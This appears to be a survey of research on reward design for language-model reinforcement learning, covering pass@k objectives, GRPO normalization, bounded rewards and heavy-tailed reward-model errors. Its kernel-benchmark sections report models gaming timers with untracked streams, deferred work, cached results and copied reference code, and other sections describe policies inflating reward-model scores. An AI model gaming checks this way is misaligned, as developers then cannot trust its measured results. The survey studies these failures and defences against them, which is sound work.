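Developers of language models often let a model attempt a problem k times and count it as solved if any answer is right. The probability of solving the problem this way is called pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1−p)^k. For answers with graded scores, the counterpart is the expected maximum of the k scores.

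Training for pass@k shifts weight toward problems the model rarely solves. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, the slope of pass@k in p is k(1−p)^(k−1), compared with 1 for average accuracy. With k = 8, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about 7.5 times its weight under average accuracy, while a problem it solves half the time gets one sixteenth of its weight.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) showed how to estimate this gradient from n answers, where n can be larger than k. In every subset of k answers, they credit each answer with how much it raises the subset's maximum reward. They trained two open models with 16 answers per problem and repeated each run three times. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved.

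| Model and task | pass@1, trained for k = 1 | pass@1, trained for k = 8 | pass@16, trained for k = 1 | pass@16, trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
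| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, the models lost 2 to 4 points of single-answer accuracy and gained 5 to 11 points with 16 answers. Walder and Karkhanis could avoid the loss by training first for k = 8 and then, after 1,500 steps, for k = 1.

The ordinary objective stalled, however, on the abstract puzzles, which came from an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Training for the best of eight answers multiplied even single-answer accuracy there by about 13 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Walder and Karkhanis think better exploration is the likely reason. Still, a model trained with any objective of this kind cannot learn from a problem where all 16 of its answers fail, because every answer then gets zero credit.

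### Early narrowing

A pretrained language model starts with strong preferences for certain solutions. Training on average reward tends to strengthen these preferences, so the model becomes more accurate but less varied. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the problem in a choice among 100 levers. The policy starts concentrated on a lever with a reward of 0.6, while the best lever has a reward of 1. When trained on mean reward, the policy stayed at 0.6. When trained on the entropic objective, it found the best lever once β was 4 or more.

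They prove that an ordinary gradient step can lower the probability of the best lever when another lever is better than average, and that a large enough β prevents this. But a β much larger than necessary slows learning.

For language models they changed GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The new advantage for an answer with reward r is

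(1/β) · [e^(βr) / (group average of e^(βr)) − 1].

With β = 2, if only one of 16 answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 2.1 instead of 0.94. If only one is wrong, it gets −0.43 instead of −0.94. The method therefore learns more from rare successes and less from rare failures.

Jiang and colleagues trained five models and tested them on six sets of competition mathematics problems. Compared with GRPO, their method raised pass@32, the share of problems solved by at least one of 32 answers, by about 4 points on average. Single-answer accuracy stayed level or rose by up to about 2 points in most set-ups. For one seven-billion-parameter model, average single-answer accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, and average pass@32 was 48.3%, compared with 45.3%. Two methods that target pass@k directly had higher pass@32, at 49.8% and 51.0%, but slightly lower single-answer accuracy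 than GRPO.

The gain varied across problems. Of the prompts examined for this model, 8% went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, while 1% went from usually to always solved. For two of the five models, the untrained version still solved more problems than the trained one when given many attempts.

Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse than plain GRPO in these tests, scoring 36.6% against 37.5% with 32 answers and 16.7% against 21.4% with one. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its advantages never being negative. An answer gets a positive advantage if it raises the maximum and zero otherwise, so nothing directly makes wrong answers less likely, and the model's output quickly loses variety. Petersen and colleagues' weights are never negative either, but their method also adds a bonus for varied output,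 which may be why it did not have the same problem.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that subtracts from each answer's credit the average credit that the other answers would have earned if that answer had not been in the batch. The corrected credits always sum to zero. With one correct answer among 16, for example, the correct answer's credit stays at 1 and each of the others changes from 0 to −1/15. The correction leaves the expected gradient the same, but it reduced the variance of the gradient estimate by 77.4% on average in a three-billion-parameter model. Pass@256 improved by 2.4% in that model and by 5.2% in a seven-billion-parameter one. Because these gains came from a better estimate of the same objective, the earlier failure is only weak evidence against the objective.

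### Discovery at test time

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in searching for a single best result. Its method, *TTT-Discover*, trains a language model on one open problem. The model makes 512 attempts at each of 50 steps, many starting from earlier good solutions, and only the best solution at the end counts. A run costs about $500.

Training maximizes an entropic objective, but a fixed β did not work well across problems. Late in training, the attempts' rewards differ only slightly, and with β = 2, a reward that is 0.01 higher gets only 2% more weight. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the rule used to set β instead. The rule chooses β for each group of attempts so that weights proportional to e^(βr) have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log 2 from equal weights. This makes the weights as concentrated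 as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally.

This rule removes the effect of the reward's scale, because multiplying every reward by ten divides β by ten. It also limits the effect of outliers, since no attempt in a group of 64 can receive more than about 31% of the weight, however large its reward. Heavy tails therefore cannot make a training step infinite, although the underlying objective might be infinite.

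Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and wrote faster code than the best human entry in a GPU programming competition. They did not beat the record on another inequality or a second programming task. Their ablation used the first programming task, where the best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best runtime, microseconds |
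|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Mean reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Mean reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Starting from earlier solutions made the largest difference. The choice of objective made little difference unless runs started this way, in which case the adaptive entropic objective did much better than the mean. Each row is a single run on one task, so the order of the top two could be luck, but the gap between the entropic objective and the mean is hard to explain by chance alone.

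### Choosing an attitude to risk

Risk aversion suits tasks where the agent must bear real losses, such as crashes or bankruptcy, though logarithmic growth is another option where gains and losses compound. Risk seeking suits searches where failures do little harm and someone keeps only the best result. It does not suit a slot machine that pays out at random, because the player pays for every losing pull and cannot reuse a winning one.

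Neither risk-seeking nor risk-averse objectives solve the problem of noisy rewards. The highest of many noisy scores is high mostly because of luck. If 1,000 equally good options have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 3.2 too high on average, and heavy-tailed noise makes the excess far larger. When Petersen and colleagues added normal noise to their rewards on one benchmark, the risk-seeking gradient remained stable, but it averages over a top fraction of each batch and never relies on a single score. CVaR is instead vulnerable to falsely low scores. If a sensor fails in 5% of runs and reports a terrible result, an agent trained on the worst 5% may learn only from sensor failures.

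Errors in the score are most dangerous for a risk-seeking agent on hard problems. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, but 91% are wrong on a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Training for the best of eight attempts gives the second problem more than 100 times the weight of the first, so the training concentrates on the problems where an apparent success is most likely to be false.

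The successes above depend on scores that are hard to raise without finding a better solution. Petersen and colleagues confirmed each recovered formula with computer algebra. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave invalid solutions a reward of zero, and anyone can verify their bound by evaluating the function that proves it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried to remove noise from measurements of gene activity, where the score is only a stand-in for biological usefulness. Their method scored better than existing ones, but the biologist who reviewed it cautioned that such improvements may not lead to new biological insights.

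Risk aversion gives only limited protection against inflated scores. CVaR averages only the worst 5% of runs, so it excludes overrated answers while they are rare. But a learned reward usually overrates the same answer every time, so a policy that always gives that answer scores high even in its worst runs.

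## Bounded and group-normalized rewards in language-model training

Developers train language models on two kinds of reward. One is the score from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The other is the result of an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It gives answer y a probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)) of being preferred to answer y′, where r is the model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Only differences between scores matter, so the score has no natural zero and no maximum. An answer that scores 5 points above another has a 99.3% chance of being preferred to it, and one that scores 10 points above it has a 99.995% chance. These probabilities are nearly the same, but if an agent is trained on the raw score, its reward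 advantage over the lowest-scoring answer is twice as large for the second answer as for the first.

Most rule-based checks give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the reward is bounded by design. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that these checks also let developers drop the KL penalty. Developers add the penalty to keep the policy near the answers a reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those. A rule-based check does not lose accuracy when the policy moves away from them. However, some checkable outcomes, such as a program's speed-up or a trading agent's profit, have no upper limit.

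### A sigmoid on the reward model's score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, turn the score back into a preference. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains the policy on

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer to the same prompt. With several reference answers, it averages the results. Raising an answer's score from level with the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward. Raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004.

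The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, and about 33,000 answer pairs from the UltraFeedback Binarized dataset. Fu and colleagues first trained the model on the preferred answers to produce the starting model. They also trained a reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts with each treatment of the reward.

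Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Running standardization | 0.03% | 1.5 |
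| Clipping at one standard deviation | 0% | 1.3 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The policies trained on unshaped, standardized or clipped scores wrote answers two to four times as long as the starting model's. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on the unshaped score produced phrases such as "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

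The table compares policies at the end of training, so the contrast looks larger than it would if a developer stopped each run at its best point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

### Why clipping and standardization failed

Running standardization subtracts the running mean μ of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation s. At any moment, the reward still increases linearly with the score, so a policy can keep gaining reward by raising the score, however high it already is.

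Clipping keeps the reward between μ − s and μ + s, but these limits move with the policy because inflated scores raise the mean. If scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest possible reward is 1. If the mean later reaches 5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the highest possible reward is 6. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed upper limit reduced reward hacking and that a lower one reduced it more, which supports this explanation.

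Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range of scores so far. This transformation is also linear, so its shape doesn't explain its success. The KL penalty may explain it, because its coefficient stayed at 0.005 while the scaling shrank the rewards. When the highest and lowest scores so far are 20 points apart, one point becomes 0.05, so the penalty counts 20 times as much relative to the reward as it would with raw scores. In a second pass through the data, however, the win rate fell with min–max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

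Under PAR, the KL penalty eventually outweighs any further gain in reward. Raising the score from 5 to 6 points above the reference adds 0.004 to the reward, while making an answer e times as likely as it was under the starting model adds 0.005 to the penalty. If the raw score were the reward, the same one-point increase would offset 200 such penalties. When the reward model's preferences exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to 1.4 points above the reference, they also stopped matching the judge's win rates. The sigmoid therefore flattens roughly where higher scores stop indicating better answers.

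Fu and colleagues also prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to 1/(1−γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is far too high to be useful for an answer whose shaped reward is at most 1. Their measurements are better evidence that PAR helps the critic, whose loss was more stable with PAR than with the unshaped score.

### What GRPO does to an outlier

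GRPO has no critic. In a group of G answers to the same prompt, it gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

which it applies to every token of the answer.

Suppose seven answers in a group of eight get a reward of 0 and the eighth gets R. The mean is R/8 and the standard deviation is √7·R/8. The eighth answer's advantage is therefore √7, about 2.65, whether R is 1 or 1,000, and each of the others gets −0.38. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G−1), whatever the rewards.

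As in PPO's batches, the outlier shrinks the differences in advantage among the other answers. Suppose seven answers have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. If the group contains only these seven, neighbouring answers differ in advantage by 0.5. If an eighth answer gets a reward of 1,000, that difference shrinks to 0.0003, and training discourages all seven almost equally, including the good ones.

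Standardization can also magnify trivial differences. If seven answers get a reward of 0.500 and one gets 0.501, the last again has an advantage of 2.65. *StructReward* (2026) leaves out groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001, but this threshold removes little more than ties. It also clips advantages at ±3, which has no effect because advantages can't reach 3 in its groups of eight.

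With random payoffs, standardization can reverse which action the agent learns to prefer. Suppose each group has one pull of a jackpot lever, which pays 1,000 on one pull in a hundred and otherwise nothing, and one pull of a fixed lever, which always pays 1. In 99% of groups, the fixed lever gets an advantage of +1 and the jackpot lever gets −1. The fixed lever's average advantage is 0.98, so the agent learns to prefer it. With four pulls of each lever, that average is still 0.95. If the agent only subtracted the mean, the fixed lever's average advantage would be −4.5 and the agent would learn to prefer the jackpot lever. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a three-action example in which dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction of the average update. Its proof that the direction stays the same applies only to rewards with two values.

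### PAR under GRPO

Fu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, with four models of between two and nine billion parameters. The win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero under PPO with the unshaped score, and that of Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with either reward.

No model collapsed under GRPO, and PAR made less difference. Llama's final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but Qwen's was slightly lower with PAR, at 81% compared with 84%. Fu and colleagues say this supports their view that PAR works largely by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO lacks.

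A second reason may be that GRPO's normalization undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. If three answers score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid compresses their rewards into the range from 0.982 to 0.998, but GRPO rescales them to advantages of −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Without the sigmoid, the advantages would be −1.2, 0 and 1.2. GRPO also applies its KL penalty separately from the advantage, so compressing the rewards does not give the penalty more weight.

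These experiments did not test PAR on much larger models or on tasks other than conversation. Language models also judged nearly all the results. To check the judging, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from the PAR run with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF. One preferred the trained policy in 70% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% for GPT-5-nano, the judge in that experiment. On individual pairs, each researcher agreed with the judge about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). However, the sample did not include the collapsed policies in the table.

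### The dispute over the standard deviation

With pass-or-fail rewards, all correct answers in a group share one advantage and all wrong answers share another, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts, but correct answers still rank above wrong ones.

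Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says that GRPO gives almost no weight to prompts the model solves about half the time.

That description is too strong. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the absolute advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division narrows the relative gap, but the evenly split group still has the larger total.

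Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the goal. With large groups, the division makes training maximize the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p, so a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much for a problem the model solves 1% of the time as for one it solves half the time. This weighting is wrong if the goal is average accuracy. Like the pass@k objectives, it favours rare successes, but it also gives the same extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves.

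Liu and colleagues' results do not settle the question, because Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, which had reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Their main finding is that the model stopped writing ever longer wrong answers without losing accuracy, and the length change is the more likely cause.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the three methods are closely related when rewards are pass or fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where that standard deviation is zero.

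Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does and Dr. GRPO does not, matters more when rewards are unbounded. A reward of 1,000 in a group with seven zeros has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 875 under Dr. GRPO. The larger advantage would let an agent learn the true value of a rare, large reward, but a single faulty reward could also dominate a training step.

### Medians and bounded advantages

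One high reward can pull the group mean above the reward of an answer that is better than most. If four answers get rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the mean is 0.7, so the second-best answer has a negative advantage. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) instead subtracts the median and divides by the median distance from it. It samples one extra answer so that the median is always the reward of an actual answer, and leaves that answer out of the update.

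Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. With two answers per prompt in the update, accuracy was 78.9% under GRPO and 83.5% under Kim's method. The gain was smaller with four answers (81.3% to 84.0%) and almost disappeared with eight (84.5% to 84.6%). Some of the gain with two answers may come from sampling a third, which is 50% more data. Kim shows that the extra answer takes little time, but a fair test would also give GRPO three answers.

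The new divisor also removes GRPO's limit on outliers. For rewards of 0, 0.1 and 3, the median is 0.1 and the median distance from it is also 0.1, so the top answer gets an advantage of 29. With pass-or-fail rewards and an odd number of answers, more than half the answers share the median reward, so the median distance is zero and only a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero.

Li and colleagues prove that choosing a better centre cannot solve the problem as long as every answer in the group has the same divisor. If the divisor ignores an outlier, the outlier's advantage can grow without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the other answers become indistinguishable. They therefore replace each reward's distance u from the centre with

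u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in size. The centre comes from robust averages of blocks of answers, which they combine using quantiles. Finally, they divide by the typical size of the transformed distances. In the earlier group with rewards of 0 to 0.6 and one of 1,000, setting κ = 1 would keep the outlier's advantage near 2.5 and leave neighbouring answers roughly 0.2 apart.

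To test this without any training, Li and colleagues altered one reward at a time in 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers. Ordinary standardization preserved 3.5% of the contrast among the other answers, while their method preserved 52%.

The gains were smaller when a four-billion-parameter model was actually trained on mathematics with a reward model. Averaged over three runs, the new advantages alone raised mean accuracy across five benchmarks by 1.0 percentage point, although accuracy fell on one of them. Making the likelihood ratios robust as well increased the gain to 4.0 points. Reward outliers therefore do not seem to have been the main obstacle in this ordinary mathematics training.

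### Speed-ups as rewards

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The KernelBench benchmark has 250 tasks, each with a reference program, and a model must write faster code that gives the same output. The natural reward is the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this reward. The median speed-up was 1.42×, the mean was 3.12× and the highest was 120×. The kernel with the highest speed-up accounts for 15% of the mean. Large speed-ups can be real. For example, one reference program multiplied a whole matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and the model made it 64 times faster by skipping the zeros.

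The same kernel can also take different amounts of time on different runs. For each kernel, CUDA-L1 reserved a GPU for 30 minutes, ran the reference and the new code in random order, and combined the measurements with a median of means over seven blocks. If a speed-up exceeded 3 or was more than twice the previous record, CUDA-L1 measured it again on another GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%.

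### False speed-ups

Timing a kernel repeatedly cannot correct an error that occurs in every run. In the first version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels started work on a separate stream, a queue of GPU operations that the benchmark's timer did not track. The timer so stopped before the work had finished, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the timer wait for every stream. Other kernels postponed the calculation until after the timing, shrank the problem or returned stored results.

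*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a public report of a similar failure in an earlier system, where a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was actually three times slower than the original.

Some false successes earn only moderate rewards. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave each correct kernel 0.3 plus its speed-up, with no cap, and gave incorrect kernels zero. Small models learned to copy the reference program, which earns only about 1.3. But if a copy is the only one of a task's 16 kernels to pass, it gets an advantage of √15, about 3.9, the same as a genuine hundredfold speed-up would get in its place. Baronio and colleagues observed that group standardization reinforced such copies disproportionately when a model could not solve the task. They switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

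*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six such tricks, including kernels that the program never calls and kernels whose output it ignores. Clipping high rewards would not catch these, because code that leaves the real work to the reference program runs at about that program's speed.

### Clipping and milestones

To limit the effect of any one kernel's speed-up, real or false, Li and colleagues standardized CUDA-L1's rewards and clipped them at ±1.5. They justify this limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, but after standardization the 1.5 is a number of standard deviations. If speed-ups have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 8, for example, only those above 15-fold are clipped. GRPO then standardizes the rewards again within each group, so a lone success among equal failures still gets the highest possible advantage. Li and colleagues introduced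 the clip together with a model that checks suspicious code and a database of known tricks, so the clip's own contribution is unclear.

Dai and colleagues replaced the speed-up with four fixed rewards:

- −1 for incorrect code
- 1 for correct code
- 2 for correct code more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary execution
- 3 for code that also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, by more than 5%

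They compared this with a raw speed-up reward in an otherwise identical system, which trains a large language model with PPO.

| Reward | Correct kernels | Faster than torch.compile | Geometric mean speed-up over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Fixed milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The milestones resemble the second measure, so some improvement on that measure is expected. The higher mean speed-up is more surprising, because the agent earned nothing extra for going beyond 5%. Dai and colleagues attribute it to outliers and differences in task difficulty, which bias the raw reward towards kernels that are easy to speed up.

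This is the most direct evidence here that a bounded reward can produce better results even on the unbounded quantity. The result may not carry over from PPO, whose critic has to predict the raw speed-ups, to GRPO, which already removes differences in scale between tasks. Dai and colleagues did not test a capped or logarithmic speed-up, either of which would keep more information about size. Their milestones give the same reward for a 1.1-fold and a 64-fold improvement over torch.compile, so they would be a poor choice for a search that needs one exceptional kernel.

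Later work does not consistently use milestones. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) gives correct code a reward of 1 plus the speed-up plus the share of the running time spent in the model's own kernels. The last term discourages what the paper calls "lazy optimization", in which the model makes valid changes that hardly affect the total running time. This term is at most 1, but the speed-up term has no upper limit.

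## Proofs and measurements of heavy-tailed errors in learned rewards

Developers can check a suspicious speed-up by timing the kernel again on another machine. They have no such check for a reward model's score, because the true quality of an answer is what the score was supposed to estimate. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Only U is available during training. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, so developers maximize

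E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y sampled from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The tail of the error determines whether the penalty protects the true utility.

### How rare errors escape the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, the KL penalty does not bound the mean proxy reward. For any target M and any positive KL budget, some policy within that budget has a mean proxy reward above M.

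Suppose the error follows a power law with P(X > t) = t⁻², so the starting policy makes an error above one million once in 10¹² answers. A new policy makes such errors once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is

10⁻⁵·log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵)·log((1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

Each of these errors exceeds one million, so the change adds at least 10 to the mean proxy reward. The actual increase is about 20, because errors above one million average two million under this power law.

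The same gain requires even less KL divergence when it comes from rarer, larger errors. The table shows, for three error distributions, the KL divergence needed to add at least 10 to the mean by making errors above a level t more common.

| Level t | New chance of exceeding it | Power law, t⁻² | Exponential, mean 1 | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
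| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 | 5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10 | 5 billion |

To add c to the mean in this way, the policy has to make X exceed t with probability c/t, which requires a KL divergence of roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The exponential distribution is the boundary case, where the divergence stays constant. For normal errors, shifting the whole distribution takes less divergence, but raising the mean by 10 still takes 50 nats.

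Making the KL penalty stronger does not help. The highest achievable value of E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) is β·log E[e^(U/β)], where the second expectation is taken under the starting policy π₀. This is the entropic objective from the discussion of risk-seeking agents, and it is infinite for every β when U has a heavy upper tail.

If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy also limits the mean reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues apply this result to the utility V to show that, if V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same mean utility as the starting policy, even if its proxy reward is enormous. They call this combination of high proxy reward and almost unchanged utility catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a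 target.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit, not that it does active harm. The policy in the example changes one answer in 100,000, so most users would notice nothing.

The theorem extends to language models because generating text involves no randomness outside the policy. Each token is added to the text so far, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore has a token-by-token policy that produces it.

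### Light-tailed errors and independence

The positive result requires the error to be light-tailed and independent of the utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that mean utility then grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided utility has no upper limit.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy reward. Because e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), the policy raises the utility V and the error X separately if they are independent. If both are standard normal and β = 0.5, each has a mean of 2 under the optimal policy, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 4 nats. Halving β doubles both means, and half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility in each case.

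The same contrast appears if a developer keeps only answers with a proxy reward above some threshold. When errors have a much heavier tail than utility, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. As the threshold rises, the mean utility of the remaining answers falls back to the average over all answers. If the errors are independent and their tail falls faster than any exponential, mean utility instead rises without limit.

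Independence between error and utility is doubtful in practice, and Kwa and colleagues show that it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, the utility V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero otherwise. Among answers with a proxy reward above 6, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by about a million to one. They give the limit of the mean utility as 0 as this threshold rises, although a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, stricter selection soon stops helping.

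Reward hacking also occurs with reward models that look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true performance. They suggest that policies with high errors also tend to have features people dislike, which would mean that error and utility are not independent.

### Whether training finds such policies

The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but training may never find it. The penalized objective has no single best policy when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, so the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case utility may grow too.

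A policy-gradient method learns only from answers it has sampled. In the power-law example, the starting policy would produce an error above one million about once in 10¹² answers, so ordinary training would be very unlikely to find one directly. Training could still reach such errors gradually if reinforcing answers with moderately inflated rewards makes answers with more inflated rewards more likely.

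To test this, Kwa and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, the word filled its answers, and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The experiment shows that training can follow a gradual path to an extreme error even with a KL penalty, but not how often real reward models contain such a path. With the artificial error, each extra "the" led directly to the next.

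Bounding the reward for each answer prevents the problem. If every reward is between 0 and 1, changing one answer in 100,000 raises the mean by at most 0.00001. PAR bounds rewards this way with a sigmoid.

Bounding the mean reward instead does not help. Suppose the objective is σ(E[U]) minus a KL penalty, where σ is the sigmoid function. A mean of 10 already gives σ(10) = 0.99995, so raising the proxy reward further gains almost nothing, and the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. The rare-error policy achieves the same mean with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, so it scores higher on this objective than a policy that improves every answer.

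### What samples from reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat, because these sequences are closer to what a policy would produce in training.

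They examined the upper tail in several ways. A probability plot compares the observed quantiles with those of a reference distribution, so a heavy tail bends away from an exponential reference line towards larger values. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. For a power law, this average estimates 1 divided by the tail index and should stay roughly constant over a range of k.

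Scores from the Pythia-based model and Starling's scores for text from Llama were approximately normal. For the Starling scores, the Hill estimator did not settle and the exponential plot bent toward a light tail. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimator was about 0.20 in part of its range. A stable value of 0.20 would mean a power law with tail index 5, but the estimate fluctuated, and Kwa and colleagues judged it consistent with a light tail.

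An automated search for high-scoring inputs found nothing extreme enough either. The best input scored 2.24 under Starling, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. It was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only 0.02. An equally improbable text would need a score of about 1.3 million to raise the mean by 10 while adding 0.01 nats.

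These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models on ordinary text, but they do not rule it out. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly miss an event that occurs once in 10¹² answers, so the conclusion assumes that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the data. The measurements also cover only the proxy reward. A light-tailed proxy usually implies a light-tailed error, but heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel out.

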